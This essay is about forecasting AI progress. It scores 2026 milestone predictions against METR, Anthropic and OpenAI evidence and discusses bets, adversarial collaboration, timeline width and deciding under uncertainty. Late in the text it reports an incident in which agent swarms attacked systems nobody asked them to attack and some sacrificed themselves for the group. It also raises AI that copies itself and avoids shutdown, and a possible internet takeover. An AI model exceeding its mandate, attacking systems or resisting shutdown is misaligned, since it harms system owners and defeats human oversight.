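The March milestone roughly came true. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gave Greenblatt's best guess, in which he had little confidence, that AI made research engineers about 1.75 times as fast. He had expected that figure at the end of the year. Anthropic's staff survey had put the speed-up at 4 times, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledged that the true figure was probably somewhat lower. Greenblatt also doubted the survey figure, but wrote that if he came to believe it, his median estimate of the wait for an Automated Coder would fall from four years to about 1.3.

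By then Greenblatt had already changed his mind about how well AI handles huge software projects whose results are easy to check. AI had become surprisingly good at them because it can write its own tests and keep fixing the program until it passes. He had expected AI's time horizon on such projects to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and now thought it was about twenty times as long. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* says that his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 had risen from around 15% to about 26%.

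The later milestones have been less accurate. By September, AI was supposed to complete most engineering tasks that take people many months. In October, OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded at 35% of research tasks that take four to eight hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. Greenblatt's example for June was a large job of that last kind, and AI was supposed to succeed at it more often than not. OpenAI's agents aren't Anthropic's, and the two companies may divide up tasks differently, but a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours is far below the September milestone.

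METR's November estimate is kinder to Anthropic's prediction. We can compare it with the milestones by using a rough formula of Greenblatt's. He assumes that a third of AI progress comes from more computing power and the rest from better algorithms, so if AI makes a company's staff work L times as fast, the overall pace becomes

⅔ × L^0.55 + ⅓

times what it was. The AI Futures Project calculated from METR's report that AI alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times the old rate. For the formula to give 1.7, L has to be about 3.7, which lies between the June and September milestones. At the low end of METR's range, L is only about 1.75. Greenblatt also considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible, and those would put L anywhere from 2.8 to 11 even if 1.7 is exactly right. So METR's figure can't tell us whether the timetable is on track, and OpenAI's task data are better evidence that it isn't.

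Progress has probably fallen between the two forecasts, and both sides have moved as Greenblatt said they should. Greenblatt now expects automation sooner. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if existing trends continued for "only a year or two longer", meaning until mid-2027 to mid-2028.

Anthropic has since complicated the final test by postponing its next big training run from November to January, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. A six-week delay could excuse a miss of at most six weeks, so a fair judge might wait until the middle of August 2027. If powerful AI hasn't arrived by then, that outcome will have been about 1.9 times as probable on Greenblatt's view (94%) as on the view he attributed to Anthropic (50%). Greenblatt has warned against reading too much into one such miss,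 but he also wants the people who made the prediction to admit that it failed.

### Where precise questions go wrong

Even a precise question may be one that only insiders can answer. Greenblatt thought that AI companies' employees would find it fairly easy to judge whether AI had automated their research, but everyone else depends on what the companies release. Anthropic could remove confidential material from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had secured the right to say when Anthropic did this and whether the findings depended on the missing material, so outsiders know how much they are taking on trust.

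Anthropic's safety policy contains a similar test. The company has to recognise a "dramatic acceleration" when AI progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might meet this threshold imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had apparently already met it. The estimate was 1.9, with a wide margin of error, so both readings are defensible even though the policy sets a numerical threshold.

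Ambiguous wording can also make a forecast hard to score. *hurtling through 2026* reviews one forecaster's expectations for the year, including a prediction about whether AI could write a publishable mathematics paper from scratch. AI agents then settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs, but several people objected that the agents couldn't have explained the results well enough to write the paper by themselves. The forecaster called their own prediction ambiguous but "beaten in spirit", which is generous but probably right.

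The most precise milestone may be the wrong one to forecast. Toby Ord prefers to forecast AI that could take over the world if it had bad goals, though nobody can check neatly whether AI has reached that point. He defends this choice by comparing it with a more precise milestone, such as AI that can replace people in 99% of remote jobs. Forecasters then focus on the last few jobs, some of which might stay human for legal reasons, and learn little about when AI becomes dangerous. I think a forecast with a vague milestone also needs precise ones, so that evidence can show some part of it to be wrong.

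### Bets

Two people who bet on a forecast have to agree on a test before either knows the result. In 2002 Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. Each staked $10,000, with the winnings going to charity. Under their rules, three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece. To pass, the computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human and rank as well as most of the people when the judges rate how human each candidate seems.

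The bet is still open, and its written rules matter. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people who chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 picked the machine as the human 73% of the time. Without written rules, Kurzweil could have claimed that he had won, and Kapor could have dismissed the result as a parlour trick. But the bet can't settle whether either man is right about the Singularity, because a computer could pass the test without ever speeding up research, or transform research while being easy to spot in conversation.

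Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu chose tests more directly related to the dispute. In April 2022, they thought people in their circle were becoming alarmed about AI too quickly, so they offered to bet up to $1,000 at even odds. They would win if no more than one of seven milestones was reached by the start of 2026. The milestones included a score above 90% on a set of competition math problems, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a billion-dollar training run, and a robot that could wash and put away dishes.

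Two people accepted. Barnett conceded in March 2023, almost three years early, and Besiroglu conceded that December. Neither had strictly lost yet, but AI went on to pass the mathematics mark in 2024 and reach gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in 2025. The bet worked about as well as a bet can, because it showed two sceptics that they had underestimated the pace of progress, and they admitted this rather than hoping to win on a technicality. Conceding didn't commit them to expecting an intelligence explosion, since AI could do everything on the list without one.

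It is wiser to bet on milestones than on the intelligence explosion itself, because a bet on the explosion is a poor deal for anyone who expects it. Suppose Nora is 60% confident of an explosion by 2032 and is offered an even bet of $1,000. Normally she would expect to gain $200. But if the explosion makes everyone rich, or kills them, her winnings will be worth little. If she values a dollar after an explosion at a tenth of a dollar now, the bet is worth 0.6 × $100 − 0.4 × $1,000 = −$340 to her. She should refuse unless she is more than about 91% confident, so we can learn almost nothing about her sincerity from her refusal.

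Someone who expects AI to destroy the world can bet on it by collecting her winnings in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't destroyed the world by the start of 2030. This amounts to a thirteen-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Such a bet is useful mainly as a public record of the forecast. Anyone who can borrow from a bank at a lower rate would do better to do that, however sure she is of disaster, because she won't have to repay the bank either if the world ends.

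### When opponents forecast together

People can also try to find out why they disagree. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks in 2023, the two groups read each other's arguments, talked, and looked for questions whose answers would bring their views closer together, a method called adversarial collaboration.

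The median worried participant initially gave a 25% chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%.

The best question they found about the near future was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Yet the participants estimated that learning the answer would close only a small part of the gap between the sceptics and the worried group. Much of the disagreement was about what would happen later, and about how to weigh theoretical arguments against the usual slowness of change. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The median sceptic gave about a 30% chance that AI would lead to a very bad outcome in that time, and the median worried participant gave about 40%.

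Both sides mostly exchanged arguments they could have met before, and the events that might have changed their minds hadn't happened yet, so we can't conclude that they were stubborn. Comparing forecasts in percentage points can also hide how much someone has changed their mind. Suppose a sceptic would go from 0.1% to 0.5% if METR found such an AI, and a worried person from 20% to 24%. The sceptic's estimate would be five times as high, a large concession, yet the gap between the two would widen from 19.9 points to 23.5.

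Later events bear on METR's question without settling it. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and that some sacrificed themselves for the group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. A sceptic from the 2023 study should be able to say how much more worried this incident makes him, and a worried participant should say how much less worried she will be if by 2030 no evaluator has found an AI that can survive on its own.

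### How wide should a timeline be?

*Broad Timelines*, Ord's essay for Forethought, recommends spreading credence over many years. His own forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. Ord notes that even Kokotajlo, who is famous for expecting AGI soon, has an interval from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord thinks a politician who understood that forecast would sum it up as having no idea when AGI will come, since it could be next year or six presidential terms away.

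He also worries that announcing a single date exposes forecasters to criticism. They may mean the year as a median, but the public treats it as the point when people can start complaining that nothing has happened. He expects some of these complaints in 2027.

Ord's forecast covers a century, but evidence can count for or against it sooner because he also attaches probabilities to nearer dates, including about a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years. A believer might say 60% and a sceptic 2%. If transformative AI arrives in that time, Ord will have given the outcome ten times the probability the sceptic did, but only a third of the probability the believer did. If it doesn't, he will have given the outcome twice the probability the believer did and slightly less than the sceptic did. Neither outcome would decisively refute or vindicate him, which is fair because he said he didn't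 know.

A broad forecast is evasive when someone says only that any date from 2027 to 2100 is "credible". It can also be evasive if it never changes. Someone who stays at 20% after strong evidence that transformative AI is close, just because the experts still disagree, is using that disagreement to avoid responding to the evidence.

Readers can detect a habit of giving overly wide ranges by checking a forecaster's record over many questions. If her 80% intervals are well calibrated, about one answer in five should fall outside them, and the chance of no misses in twenty independent questions is only about 1%. A forecaster whose intervals always contain the answer is therefore making them too wide, and she could tell her readers more by narrowing them.

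Ord warns politicians against a different abuse, which is using uncertainty about a date as an excuse to choose the one they like. If experts give a nearby volcano a 20% chance of erupting next year, a mayor can't plan as if it won't erupt just because the experts also consider that outcome credible.

### A line of retreat

Sometimes people could state the odds that a belief is true but are too afraid to consider them. Yudkowsky's *Leave a Line of Retreat* (2008) suggests picturing in detail how you would live if a cherished belief were false, before asking whether it is. Losing your job, for instance, is less frightening once you have worked out how long your savings would last.

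A believer in the Singularity might imagine being 60 in a world where AI is only a useful tool. She would need a pension and perhaps a different job, and she would have to explain herself to friends she had warned. If she expected AI to cure her father's illness, she would have to think about his dying. A sceptic could imagine machines doing his research better than he does, and ask what purpose he would then have. Vinge did something similar in public when he listed the symptoms of a failed Singularity. One of his scenarios for a world without a Singularity was a golden age.

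The exercise makes it easier to consider evidence but doesn't supply any, and it can create its own bias. In 1978 the psychologist John Carroll reported that people asked to imagine a particular candidate winning the 1976 American presidential election came to think that result more likely. A believer who imagines a quiet 2050 may likewise become too confident that it will be quiet. She can reduce that risk by imagining both futures and checking afterwards whether her probability estimate has changed without new evidence.

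### Acting without being convinced

Big decisions usually don't require firm beliefs, though the idea that they do creates much of the pressure to be certain. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of B should the danger be real, it is worth taking when the probability of the danger is above C/B. Suppose an intelligence explosion would do 100 units of damage to an unprepared country. A measure that prevents half of that damage is worthwhile above a probability of 2% if it costs 1 unit, but only above 40% if it costs 20.

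People who disagree about the Singularity can therefore agree on some policies. Putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, which Amodei proposed in September, would be a fairly small burden and would also help if AI turned out to be a normal technology with security flaws. The legal speed limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) could be a much larger burden, so to justify them a government would need to consider a Singularity more probable or be more confident that the limits would work.

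Career choices work similarly. Suppose Tara can take a job that does 10 units of good if transformative AI comes by 2032 and 2 if it doesn't, or start a doctorate that does 3 units if it comes by then and 8 if it doesn't. The job is better if her probability is above 46%. At 60% she should take the job, and persuading herself that the probability is 95% wouldn't change that choice. It would only make her less likely to notice when her probability fell below 46%. Ord reasoned this way about writing another book, which would need about five years to have an effect. With a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps 80% of its expected value.

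The obvious objection is that this arithmetic can justify acting on any probability, however small. If the loss is large enough, C/B can be arbitrarily small, so someone could invent a sufficiently terrible disaster and demand money to prevent it, even at odds of one in a trillion. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. A believer could lose every argument about the evidence and still carry on as before by pointing to the size of the stakes.

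The objection doesn't apply to most of the present dispute. People insure against risks of 5% or 20%. Even the median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's study gave a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, and 0.1% of eight billion people is eight million. Governments pay astronomers to look for asteroids, though the odds of a catastrophic impact are far smaller.

The objection to relying on tiny probabilities has more force against what an individual can achieve. The danger may be 10% likely, but one researcher might reduce it by only a millionth of a percentage point. Voters also have a tiny chance of changing the outcome, and many still vote. But we know roughly how votes add up, whereas an AI policy could easily backfire, for example by driving research into secrecy. When we can't tell whether an action makes a disaster slightly more or less likely, the enormous number of lives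 at stake doesn't give us a reason to take it.

Ignoring all probabilities below some cut-off would stop the mugger, but it would also let a government split one serious danger into a thousand small ones and ignore each of them. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that every theory must either chase tiny chances of vast rewards, sometimes refuse a vast reward to avoid a tiny extra risk, or rank options inconsistently.

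A person can keep her conduct answerable to evidence without solving that paradox. Someone who works on AI risk at a credence of 20% can write down the figure at which she would leave for other work, say 3%, and what evidence might lower her credence that far. If no figure above zero would make her leave, evidence no longer affects what she does, though it may still change what she believes.
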